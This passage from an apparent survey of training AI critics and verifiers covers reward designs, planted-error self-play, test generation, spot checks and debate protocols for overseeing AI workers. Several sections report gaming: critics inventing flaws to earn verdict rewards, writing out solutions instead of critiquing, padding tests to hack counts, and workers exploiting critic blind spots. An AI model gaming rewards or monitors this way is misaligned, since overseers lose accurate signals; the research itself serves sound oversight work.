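| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Two stages, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

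The two-stage method improved the verdicts by 13.5 percentage points over CTRL but the revised answers by only 2.5. The better verdicts would help a person decide whether to trust an answer, even though the worker made little use of them. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct judgment and successful revision. Neither reward checks whether the alleged flaws exist, so a critic can still reach a correct verdict for an invented reason.

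*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent partway through a task. During training, the agent pauses at a random step and the critic writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent, whose parameters stay fixed, then finishes the task once with each piece. The critic earns 1 for advice that leads to success and 0 for advice that leads to failure, and it gets no verdict reward.

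Good advice sometimes gets a reward of 0 through bad luck. But averaging five attempts for each piece of advice led to about the same final performance, so the researchers kept the version that used less compute.

One set of tasks requires the agent to combine facts from several documents. A small agent succeeded in 21.6% of cases without a critic, 23.3% with an untrained critic of the same size, and 46.9% with the trained critic. Most of the gain therefore came from the training. The same critic raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a larger model not used in the training, from 38.6% to 51.0%. Transfer was less reliable on other tasks, and in web research one trained critic lowered another agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

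In mathematics, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the worker to follow instead of criticizing its work. Suppose a good hint leads the worker to the right answer 60% of the time. A complete, correct solution that the worker copies faithfully succeeds every time, so training favors the solution over the hint. Wrong solutions become rarer because copying them always fails. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that solving the task for the worker can be the best possible strategy under this reward.

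A critic like this is of little use for oversight because it can ignore the worker's attempt and can help only with problems it can solve itself.

Tasks that require searches or actions limit the problem, because the critic can't write out a solution that depends on information nobody has retrieved yet. Polezhaev and colleagues caution that tool use doesn't rule it out. In one of their web research examples, the advice was to submit a particular paper title. The agent had already found that title, so the advice was correct and useful, but it named no flaw.

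### A planted error

A developer who plants an error knows exactly where it is, so they can easily measure the critic's recall on planted errors and reward it for locating a flaw. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, learned partly from bugs that people had planted. *SPC* (self-play critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to plant errors that are hard to find.

This model, the "sneaky generator", takes a correct step from a mathematical solution, chooses one of five kinds of error, and rewrites the step to include it. The five kinds are faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, and an unsuitable approach. For the equation 3(x + 2) = 21, it might change the correct step 3x + 6 = 21 to 3x + 2 = 21.

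The altered step might still be correct, so a validator checks it by having a solver model finish the solution several times each from the original step and the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. In the example, the original step leads to x = 5, while the altered step leads to x = 19/3 unless the solver notices the error.

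This test needs only the final answer to each problem, so nobody has to label individual steps. But it can mislabel a step. If the solver could still reach the right answer from an altered step 30% of the time, four attempts would all fail 24% of the time. A correct but confusing step could also make the solver fail. And real errors that the solver corrects never reach the critic.

The critic then reads the problem, the solution so far and the step. If it detects a planted error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, it gets −1 and the generator gets +1. The generator also gets −1 for a step that fails to derail the solver. A critic that saw only planted errors could win every game by calling each step wrong, so Chen and colleagues mix in correct steps.

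The generator also needs both conditions. When the researchers left the failed alterations out of its training, the share of its altered steps that derailed the solver fell from 21.5% before the games began to 12.1%. When they included the failed alterations, the share rose to 33.6% instead.

The strength of the opponent also matters. After one round of training for both models, the generator fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0% on ProcessBench, a test with errors from real model-written solutions. The updated generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games instead raised accuracy to 77.7%. This may be because a critic learns little from errors it already catches.

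Before the games, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench was 70.8%, so practice with planted errors helped with natural ones. The critic also raised a 32-billion-parameter worker's score on MATH-500 from 78.0% to 83.0% when it checked each step and could request up to five rewrites.

The results on DeltaBench, which contains much longer solutions from reasoning models, are less encouraging. Average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the critic found fewer of the faulty steps:

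| DeltaBench | Before the games | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps that the critic flagged | 64.0% | 52.8% |
| Correct steps that the critic accepted | 45.9% | 68.2% |
| Share of flagged steps that were faulty | 54% | 62% |

The last row follows from the first two, because the test contains equal numbers of faulty and correct steps. The later critic raised fewer false alarms than the earlier one but missed almost half of the errors. An engineer with little time might still prefer it. If a missed error is dangerous, the earlier critic might be better, although it flagged more than half of the correct steps.

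### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Simple planted errors are easier to find than real ones, so a critic's score on them can overstate how well it finds real errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of RTL, the code that describes the circuits of a computer chip. On the same set of designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which language models had introduced while writing the code, and 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. However, the planted bugs were mechanical changes to a single operator. A generator trained to fool the critic should produce harder ones, but this comparison didn't test one.

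Letting a model make errors by accident can produce more natural ones. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing software and collected the cases where they broke something. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave 2% better results than training on 3,000 bugs from another dataset. The models were learning to repair software rather than to criticize it, so the result supports using the method for critics only indirectly.

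Planted errors can look natural to people. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell planted bugs from real ones and were right in 55% of 377 judgments. This is weak evidence about how hard the bugs are to find, since the participants knew they were looking at bugs and only had to judge whether each was planted or real.

Even a close match between planted and natural errors may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted errors in multiplication with errors that the models made themselves. With 10,000 planted errors drawn for each natural one, 95% to 99% of the natural errors had an exact match, depending on the model. Training on the planted errors still failed to teach the models to correct themselves. Correcting one's own work differs from criticizing someone else's, but the result is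 a reason not to judge a training set only by how realistic its errors look.

In online training, the worker makes new natural errors in every round, but someone or something has to identify them. Planted errors come with labels and can supplement natural errors, for example when some kinds are rare. A fair test of the critic still needs errors that a worker made without being asked to.

### A flaw that proves itself

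When the worker writes programs, the critic can back its claim with a failing test. In *RLAC*, the critic only has to supply the test's input. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the critic to state the correct output as well, so the test can be used later on problems that have no reference solution.

The extra requirement gives the critic a new way to cheat. If it states the wrong expected output, even a correct program fails the test. For instance, a test might require the billing program to count an invoice from 23:30 on 31 March as an April invoice. A correct program would count it as a March invoice and fail.

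Xu and colleagues prevent this with a reference solution known to be correct. In the first stage of training, the critic gets a reward of 1 only if the reference solution produces the output the critic stated. Tests copied from the problem's examples earn nothing. This keeps the tests valid, but the critic can still earn the reward with trivial tests, such as sorting an empty list, that almost every program passes.

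The second stage therefore adds a condition. The critic sees a faulty program and earns 1 only if the reference solution passes the test and the faulty program fails it. The faulty programs come from the worker's most recent training steps, so the critic practices on the kinds of bugs the worker currently produces.

Training can't easily start with the second stage, because a weak critic almost never writes a test that is both valid and exposes the bug. Nearly all of its attempts would score 0, and it would learn very little. The researchers switched to the second stage when about 75% of the critic's tests were valid. Reaching that point took 200 training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

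The same model acts as both worker and critic. After training, it writes several programs for each problem and one test for each program, then runs every test on every program and selects the program that passes the most tests. The table compares the selected programs with the average single attempt for the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of programming problems.

| Problems | Model | Average single attempt | Selected by the model's own tests | Gain |
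|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Before training | 14.4% | 18.7% | 4.3 points |
| TACO | After training | 24.1% | 35.4% | 11.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 14.5 points |
| LiveCodeBench | After training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 11.8 points |

Selection became much more valuable on TACO but slightly less valuable on LiveCodeBench. The programs also improved, so the gain from selection depends on more than the quality of the tests. During training, the worker's reward came only from the tests in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how a worker would behave if it could earn rewards by passing the critic's tests.

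Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how often this selection goes wrong. Let N be the number of programs, at least one of which is correct, and K the number of tests. Let α be the share of tests that are invalid, and δ the share of tests that are valid and expose a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, then:

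chance of selecting a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K × (δ − α)² / 2)

With 16 programs, 200 tests, δ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, the chance is at most 2.9%. If α rises to 0.20, the formula gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Invalid tests can cancel out the benefit of good ones, so the first stage focuses on validity. The experiments on TACO used only 16 tests per problem, too few for the formula to guarantee anything at these rates.

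A confirmed bug can still be unimportant. The critic earns the same reward for a crash on a bizarre input as for a mistake in every invoice, so it has an incentive to look for whichever bug is easiest to expose. Asking for several tests at once also makes the obvious rewards, such as the number or share of correct tests, open to reward hacking, so Xu and colleagues avoided it. A critic could raise the number by adding easy tests, or raise the share by writing only safe ones.

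The validator can be wrong too. In *RTLReviewBench*, most reviewers at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. An audit traced all of these apparent misses to three items where the simulation was at fault. A critic trained on those items would have lost reward for being right.

All of these rewards depend on tasks where the truth is already available from experts, an answer key or a reference solution. Once trained, the critic can work without these sources, but the experiments mostly test it on other tasks that someone can grade. They give much less reason to trust the critic on work such as a business strategy, where a revision may look better without being better.

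| What earns the reward | Source of truth | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| A correct overall verdict | Expert scores or an answer key | The verdict is right but the alleged flaws are invented |
| A correct verdict and a sound critique | Expert scores, plus a meta-verifier or human critiques | The critic learns what its grader accepts, or reports only some of the flaws |
| A correct revised answer or a successful task | An answer key or the outcome of the task | The critic approves everything, objects to everything or solves the task itself |
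| Detection of a planted error | Solutions completed from the original and altered steps | The critic learns to find planted errors but misses natural ones |
| A failing test | A reference solution and a program run | Tests are invalid or trivial unless the reward excludes them, and real bugs may be unimportant |

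## Is it better to judge everything or to check a few points?

A few well-chosen checks can replace a full evaluation when one flaw is enough to reject the work and the critic is good at finding one. This saves most of the work of validation, which matters if validation requires a person or a long experiment. But developers learn little about how many flaws the work contains or how serious they are, and nothing about the flaws the critic overlooks.

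### Two ways to judge everything

Batch judging usually takes one of two forms. One is a learned score, where a model reads each output and returns a number used as the reward. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses such scores to train a worker on mathematics and other tasks. Each batch contains 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, so scoring every attempt once takes 1,024 evaluations.

The other form splits an output into separate claims and checks each one. For the biographies in *RLAC*, with 120 people, ten biographies per person and about 30 claims in each, this comes to 36,000 lookups per round of training. Training with FactTune-FS, an existing method that checks every claim, raised an 8-billion-parameter worker's share of correct facts from 0.653 to 0.867. Training on the scores of ArmoRM, a fixed reward model, raised it only to 0.723.

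A model can also judge several attempts at the same task together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small scoring model to do this. A worker writes up to 64 solutions to a math problem. The scoring model then takes the worker's internal representations of all the final answers and estimates how likely each one is to be correct. Unlike a model that sees one attempt at a time, it can use agreement between attempts. Picking the answer with the highest estimate was up to 6% more accurate than strong existing methods.

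Scoring 16 solutions takes 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads all 16 and picks one takes about 130 seconds. The system can therefore score intermediate answers and stop as soon as one looks reliable. This gave the same accuracy as the comparison methods in less than half the time. But each score is only a number, so an engineer can use the scores to rank the attempts but not to locate the errors in them.

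### Three ways to pick a few points

Sparse checking can be random, critic-directed or uncertainty-directed. In random checking, every step is equally likely to be checked. In critic-directed checking, the validator checks the steps the critic flags as suspect. In uncertainty-directed checking, a model first judges everything, and the validator checks only the cases where that model is unsure.

Suppose the billing log of 200 steps contains two flaws, and the engineer has half an hour, enough for five checks. If the engineer picks five steps at random, the chance that both flaws are among the 195 unchecked steps is:

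(195/200) × (194/199) = 0.95

The engineer therefore finds a flaw about 5% of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks of the computations that AI companies run for their clients, gives a convenient approximation for larger cases. If a share π of the steps gets checked and k steps are flawed:

chance of finding at least one flaw ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

Random checks work well only if flaws are common. If the log had 20 flaws instead of two, five random checks would find at least one about 40% of the time.

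Now suppose a critic reads the whole log and names five suspicious steps, and in 60% of such logs at least one of the five is flawed. If the engineer spends the same half hour checking these five steps instead of five random ones, they are twelve times as likely to find a flaw. To do as well with random checks, they would have to check 74 steps, which takes more than seven hours.

Even a mediocre critic that found flaws only 10% of the time would do twice as well as chance. However, its failures may follow a pattern that the worker can learn to exploit during training.

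### What only random checks can measure

When a critic chooses what to check, the results don't describe the work as a whole. If the critic flags five of 200 steps and four turn out to be flawed, the 80% rate applies only to the flagged steps and gives no information about the other 195. Randomly checking steps that the critic cleared can provide an estimate of how many of those are flawed.

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 short billing scripts and reports flaws in 100 of them, and the validator confirms 75. An engineer picks 50 of the 900 cleared scripts at random, examines each one in full and finds two that are flawed. The best estimate is that 4% of the cleared scripts, or 36, are flawed. The critic would then have caught 75 of 111 flawed scripts, a recall of 68%.

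This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the engineer repeated the exercise many times, but it is imprecise. With two flawed scripts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 14%. The critic may have missed only four flawed scripts or more than 120, so its recall could be anywhere from 38% to 94%. A narrower interval requires more audits, and each must be a complete inspection. For 200-step logs that take 20 hours each to audit, 50 audits would take 1,000 hours.

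*PaperAnchor* (2026) uses a random sample to measure errors in papers drafted by AI agents. Before looking at any checker's verdict, the researchers drew 300 of the 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. Two models audited each number against the raw data. Both found the same 13 numbers (about 4%) to be wrong, while another 9 were in dispute.

The paper also gives a reason to check everything when a complete check is quick. Its checker reruns the calculation behind every number. It caught 11 of 13 errors that people had found, while an AI agent that audited the numbers caught 2. The checker's main run took 33 minutes, so checking only some of the numbers would have saved little time.

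Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether staff still understand the research that AI produces for them. They recommend that organizations choose at least some of these audits at random to track trends over time. If 25% of audits would end in failure, 17 random ones have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, if only 1% would fail, the chance is 16%. Random audits can therefore detect a general decline in understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous gap.

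If flaws are rare enough, checking stops being worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a break-even rate from the average time it takes to find a flaw, the time needed to repair it, and the cost of letting it through:

break-even rate = time to find / (cost if missed − time to repair)

If finding a flaw takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the break-even flaw rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that flaws are rarer than this, a developer needs 352 random audits in a row that find no flaw.

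A wrong belief about the error rate can lead a reviewer to miss errors. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked business briefs that contained nine figures each. When Lijo gave it an error rate one-tenth of the writer's true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through.

### How many checks does a critic save?

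*RLAC* directly compares critic-directed checking with checking every claim. For eight-sentence biographies written by the larger worker, the critic-directed method used about 77,000 validator calls and reached a factual score (the share of facts that are correct) of 0.889. Checking every claim took about 439,000 calls and reached 0.867.

| Worker and length of biography | Calls, every claim | Calls, critic | Reduction | Score, every claim | Score, critic |
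|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 4 sentences | 214,911 | 57,600 | 3.7-fold | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| 4 billion parameters, 8 sentences | 341,657 | 48,000 | 7.1-fold | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| 8 billion parameters, 4 sentences | 168,735 | 38,400 | 4.4-fold | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| 8 billion parameters, 8 sentences | 438,949 | 76,800 | 5.7-fold | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The reduction is greater for longer biographies because checking every claim takes more calls as the number of claims grows, while the critic makes four allegations about each biography regardless of its length. With ten biographies for each of 120 people, four allegations per biography require 4,800 calls per round, so the 76,800 calls correspond to 16 rounds.

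The advantage in quality is less certain than the reduction in calls. For the larger worker and eight sentences, the scores differ by only 0.022, and the test covered 50 people. The worker trained with the critic gave fewer false facts per biography (3.0 against 3.8) but also slightly fewer correct ones (24.3 against 25.1). It seems safest to conclude that training with the critic gave about the same quality with less than a fifth of the calls.

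In the programming experiment, the critic-directed method ran 192,000 tests, while a method that runs a fixed set of tests on every program ran 7.86 million. Much of this 41-fold reduction comes from using less data, since the critic-directed method trained on 2,000 problems and the other on about 22,000. Per problem, the critic-directed method ran 96 tests and the other about 357, a reduction of less than fourfold. The critic-directed method also had a slightly higher average score across several programming benchmarks, at 53.2 against 52.3 for one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 for another.

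These counts exclude the computation needed to train the critic and to have it read each output and write its allegations. If the validator is a human expert, this computation probably costs little compared with the expert's time. If the validator only runs a short program, writing one clever test may take more computation than running dozens of ordinary ones, and the critic is then worth having only if its tests are better.

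### Sending only the uncertain cases to an experiment

A model's uncertainty can also determine what the validator examines. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checks the claims of AI research agents against their sources. A small model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it, and a larger, more expensive model judges the rest. This saves money but relies on the small model's confidence being justified, because the larger model doesn't check the claims it accepts.

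*Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same principle to train a worker whose outputs take a lot of computation to test. The worker proposes changes to machine-learning programs, such as a new formula for the artificial neurons in an image classifier. The validator is an experiment that trains a model with the change and checks whether the model performs better.

Their critic predicts whether a proposed change to a program will improve the program's score, lower it or leave it the same, which is a broader job than looking for flaws. To make this prediction, it reads summaries of the current program and the proposed change and compares them on a list of criteria written for the task.

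The researchers trained the critic on about 26,500 proposed changes whose results they already knew from experiments. They first trained it to imitate critiques that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote for about 11,000 of these changes. Gemini wrote eight critiques of each change without being given the result, and the researchers kept one that predicted it correctly. If all eight were wrong, they gave Gemini a hint that ruled out its most common wrong answer and had it try eight more times. If those attempts also failed, they gave it the result and had it write a critique to match. This last method produced almost a quarter of the critiques.

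The critic then trained with GRPO on the other 15,500 changes, earning +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers used equal numbers of improvements, ties and losses, because a critic trained on unbalanced data would learn to always predict the most common one. This stage improved a 9-billion-parameter critic only when it used the written criteria. Its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.7% with them, but fell from 54.6% to 40.3% without them, as the critic's analyses became shorter and more superficial.

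On 1,500 test examples, a larger critic with 35 billion parameters predicted which of the three results would occur with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 36.4% before training and 46.6% for Gemini. The test is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because it had already failed eight times in a row on about two-thirds of the examples, compared with 56% of the full collection. Adjusting for this still leaves a clear difference, with the critic at about 65% and Gemini at about 51%. As in other methods that reward only the verdict, the critic can be right for the wrong reasons.

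An accuracy of 63% is too low to replace the experiments altogether, so Bai and colleagues have the critic write 16 critiques of each idea. If at least 13 of them agree, their verdict determines the worker's reward. Otherwise, a real experiment determines it. The reward is +1 for an improvement and −1 for anything else.

Only 36.3% of the ideas needed an experiment, so the same number of experiments provided rewards for 2.75 times as many ideas. With a budget of 10,000 experiments, a worker could train for about 110 steps instead of 40. The table shows the average normalized score of the workers' proposals after training, over 11 areas of machine learning.

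| Worker | Experiment for every idea | Experiment only when the critic is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| 35 billion parameters | 19.29 | 24.55 |

The workers with the critic did better, so in this case many rewards with some errors were more useful than fewer reliable ones. In a test, the agreement rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors while sending about 30% of the ideas to an experiment. The larger critic misjudged whether an idea was an improvement 32% of the time. At that error rate, roughly one in seven of the rewards given without an experiment would be wrong.

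The 2.75-fold figure doesn't measure time or total computation. Over 110 steps with 256 ideas each, the critic wrote about 450,000 critiques, or 45 for every experiment. Writing that many critiques is worthwhile if an experiment takes hours, but not if it takes seconds.

The critic was also not updated during this training. A larger share of ideas needed an experiment than the 30% the researchers expected from their test, possibly because the worker had moved toward ideas that were harder for the critic to judge. But the critic had learned from Gemini's ideas, so a different worker's ideas may have been less familiar to it from the start.

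In a separate test of whether further training helps, the critic picked the most promising of 16 ideas before each experiment, and Gemini was the worker. With 30 experiments per task, the average score was 38.77 without a critic, 39.85 with Gemini as the critic and 41.51 with the trained 9-billion-parameter critic. On four of the tasks, the researchers also kept training the critic on the results as they came in. In one method, a copy of the critic that could see the results guided the original's predictions word by word. This raised the final score in all eight cases (four tasks with two sizes of critic). Continuing with GRPO helped in only four of the eight, perhaps because improvements become rarer as the program gets better, and a critic can earn rewards by predicting failure every time.

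### When is one disputed step enough?

Theoretical work on debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge, shows when checking one chosen point can replace checking everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one model writes out every step of its work. Its opponent, acting as the critic, can point to one step that it says is wrong. The judge examines only that step and the earlier results it depends on. The first model loses if the step is wrong, and its answer stands if the step is right or the opponent names none.

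This works because a wrong final answer means that at least one step does not follow from the steps before it, and an honest opponent can find that step by redoing the work. If every step is correct, no accusation can succeed. According to the theorem, for work with T steps, each model needs computation roughly proportional to T × log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant however large T becomes. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest model and the judge.

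*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. For a computation made of s simple logical operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With a million operations, about 20 bits identify the disputed one, one bit gives its claimed result and two bits give its inputs.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The 2023 theorems cover only work that a person could verify by reading all of it, given enough time. Every mistake must appear as a wrong step, so the strategy paper that never mentions the supplier would pass unless the instructions included a step such as "list every supplier and check where it delivers". Both models must be able to predict how a person would judge any step. The opponent must also find the error, and *RLAC* needs the same condition for its search to replace the full checklist.

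Human judgment is also noisy. One person may consider a study sound while another sees a serious flaw in it. In the 2023 paper, the first model therefore estimates how likely a person is to agree with each judgment, and the judge tests the disputed estimate by asking many people. The result must not depend too heavily on small differences in these probabilities. If each one shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K².

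A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The theorem then guarantees only that the correct side wins at least 60% of the time, though repeating the debate makes the outcome more reliable. The constants come from a proof and are not a recommendation for practice, but because of them, the theorem alone does not show that such oversight is feasible.

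Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two debating models will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They ask what a judge can verify without an opposing model. Random spot checks are enough for tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the individual judgments is wrong.

Suppose an AI model sorts 1,000 customer reviews into positive and negative ones and reports which kind is more common. Suppose also that the majority is large enough that the answer could be wrong only if more than 5% of the reviews were in the wrong group. If that many were, checking 59 reviews at random would find at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated, because later questions can depend on earlier answers.

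In the billing migration, by contrast, a single wrong step can corrupt every invoice. If the result depends on every answer being right, a judge without a critic may have to check them all. A critic is therefore most valuable when one rare mistake can ruin the outcome.

### What does a sparse reward leave out?

The idea of giving rewards for only part of an AI system's behavior predates critics based on language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed a simple experiment in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart but receives its reward in only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether the agent could still learn almost as quickly as with a reward in every episode.

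For language models, the answer depends partly on what developers do with unchecked outputs. Developers can leave these outputs out of training or guess a reward for them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) guessed rewards on mathematical problems by treating the worker's most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first, then collapsed because the worker kept learning from its own wrong answers. Providing true answers for a random selection of problems did not prevent the collapse.

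Some wrong guesses do more damage than others. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12 and three answer 15, so the majority vote rewards the five. If 15 is correct, the update pushes all eight attempts in the wrong direction. If neither answer is correct, the guess does less harm, because the true answer would have given all eight the same score and caused no change. Wang and colleagues compare the update from the guessed answer with the update from the true one, and by that measure the first mistake is twice as large as the second.

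They therefore trained small classifiers to predict which guesses were wrong and how much damage each would do. They supplied true answers for the cases predicted to be most harmful and removed the other doubtful ones from training. With true answers for only 20% of the problems, the workers consistently did better than with majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with true answers for every problem.

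Even a correct check can provide little information. The reward is all-or-nothing, so work with one flaw gets the same reward as work with ten. This becomes a serious problem for long work. If each step independently has a 3% chance of being flawed, only 0.2% of 200-step logs are free of flaws. A perfect critic would then reject all eight attempts in a group 98% of the time, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. Scoring shorter passages separately, as *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* does, can restore some of those differences.

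A random check has the opposite weakness in that it often misses errors. If eight biographies each contain one false claim among 30, and the validator checks one random claim in each, all eight pass 76% of the time. The average reward over many biographies still accurately measures the share of correct claims, but the worker needs many outputs before this signal can be distinguished from chance.

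A reward of 0 or 1 also ignores how severe a flaw is, for both the worker and the critic. The validator could estimate the harm of each confirmed flaw, but that takes judgment beyond running a test. With batch judging, the judge can weigh all the flaws in an output against each other, provided it finds them and understands their consequences.

Checking only a few points also lets developers collect more labels and get them sooner. Suppose a batch contains 1,024 billing logs and engineers check five steps in each, at six minutes per step. This takes 512 hours, or one working day for 64 engineers. Reading all the logs in full would take the same team 40 working days. But if more capable models learn more from each label, developers may do better with far fewer labels, each based on a longer inspection.

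Delay can be a problem even when there are enough labels. An agent that needs approval for a risky action has to wait for the review. In online training, late labels describe an older version of the worker, and the current version may no longer make the same mistakes. Adding engineers can shorten the queue without making any single check faster. If one experiment takes six hours, testing even one idea per batch delays the next update by that long, unless the worker trains on the critic's verdict in the meantime.

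## Many short critiques or one long investigation?

A developer can use a critic's compute for one long investigation or many short critiques. In a long investigation of the billing log, the critic might trace a suspicious total back through several scripts and rerun them. The same compute could instead produce eight short critiques, each based on a fresh reading of the log. Short critiques work well if they identify different flaws and something removes their false alarms. A long investigation suits flaws that take several steps to expose, with each step building on the last.

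### What extra critiques add

Suppose a short critique finds a particular flaw with probability p. If the critiques are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance that at least one of n critiques finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, eight critiques find the flaw 94% of the time. False alarms grow by the same formula. If each critique has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in sound work, eight critiques raise at least one false alarm 34% of the time. If 20 of 100 billing logs contain a flaw, eight critiques per log would flag about 19 of the flawed logs, but also about 27 of the 80 sound ones.

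A validator can filter the reports. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. Each critique then produces a confirmed real flaw in 27% of flawed logs and a confirmed false alarm in 0.5% of sound ones. With eight critiques, these figures rise to 92% and 4%, so the engineer receives 18 flawed logs and 3 sound ones. This assumes that the validator's mistakes are also independent. If it always makes the same mistake about the same flaw, the 92% falls to 85%. If the validator uses half the budget, only four critiques are possible, and they find 72% of the flaws.

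The weakest assumption is that short critiques are independent of each other. Suppose a short critique has a 0.6 chance of finding each of half the flaws and never finds the others. The average chance is still 0.3, but eight critiques find only about 50% of the flaws, and further critiques add almost nothing.

| Critiques | Flaw found, independent critiques | Flaw found, half of flaws invisible | False alarm | Flaw found, after filter | False alarm, after filter |
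|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 10% | 47% | 1% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 19% | 72% | 2% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% | 34% | 92% | 4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 50% | 56% | 99.3% | 8% |

The filtered columns assume that the critiques are independent. One long investigation would have to find the flaw 94% of the time to match eight independent critiques, but 50% would be enough if the short critiques share blind spots.

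Real critiques do tend to miss the same errors. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested critics on 16 model-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. Two reviews would have found 79% if their misses were independent, but adding reviews hardly changed the share. It raised the share only from 66% to 71% for the researchers' own method, which rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block separately.

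How much repetition helps also depends on the material. Eight runs of a smaller model found about 90% of the faulty steps in competition proofs but missed about 40% of the known errors in 100 research papers.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) supports the same conclusion for programming. In its experiment, a model wrote eight programs per problem and then chose one based on its own verdicts. About 43% of the choices were correct with one verdict per program, and about 48% with eight. A perfect judge would have reached 54%, so the extra verdicts closed less than half of the gap.

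### More reasoning or more samples?

Pandit and colleagues compared depth and breadth directly on *Hard2Verify*, a set of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. The errors arose naturally. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a critic can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. Expert graders marked 42% of the steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

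The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches. A critic that accepts every step catches no wrong ones, so it scores 0.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much text they write before answering. Going from low to high raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score from 59.69 to 70.93 and the 120-billion-parameter model's from 61.46 to 74.64. To test whether many short reviews would also help, the researchers collected 32 reviews of each solution from the smaller model at its low setting. They repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of these and took the majority verdict on each step, but the score barely changed.

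Pandit and colleagues' explanation is that a critic has to work through a proof one step after another, so more time for each step helps more than several rushed judgments. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they asked for a verdict on every step, instead of only the number of the first wrong step, GPT-5's score for locating the first error rose from 69.72 to 75.66. Some weaker models got worse, perhaps because checking each step more closely helps only if the model can judge the steps.

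However, the experiment tested only one way of combining the short reviews, and majority voting is a poor way to find rare errors.

### Majority vote or any valid objection?

The eight critiques each find a flaw with probability 0.3, so if one valid objection is enough to reject the work, the critic catches the flaw 94% of the time. If at least five of the eight must object, it catches the flaw only 6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single critique. The majority rule also nearly eliminates false alarms, because at least five independent critiques would have to be wrong at once.

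A majority vote reinforces whichever verdict is more common. If each critique had a 70% chance of finding the flaw, the same rule would catch it 81% of the time. For a flaw that most critiques miss, extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely. An objection is also more informative than an approval because it can point to a specific step to check.

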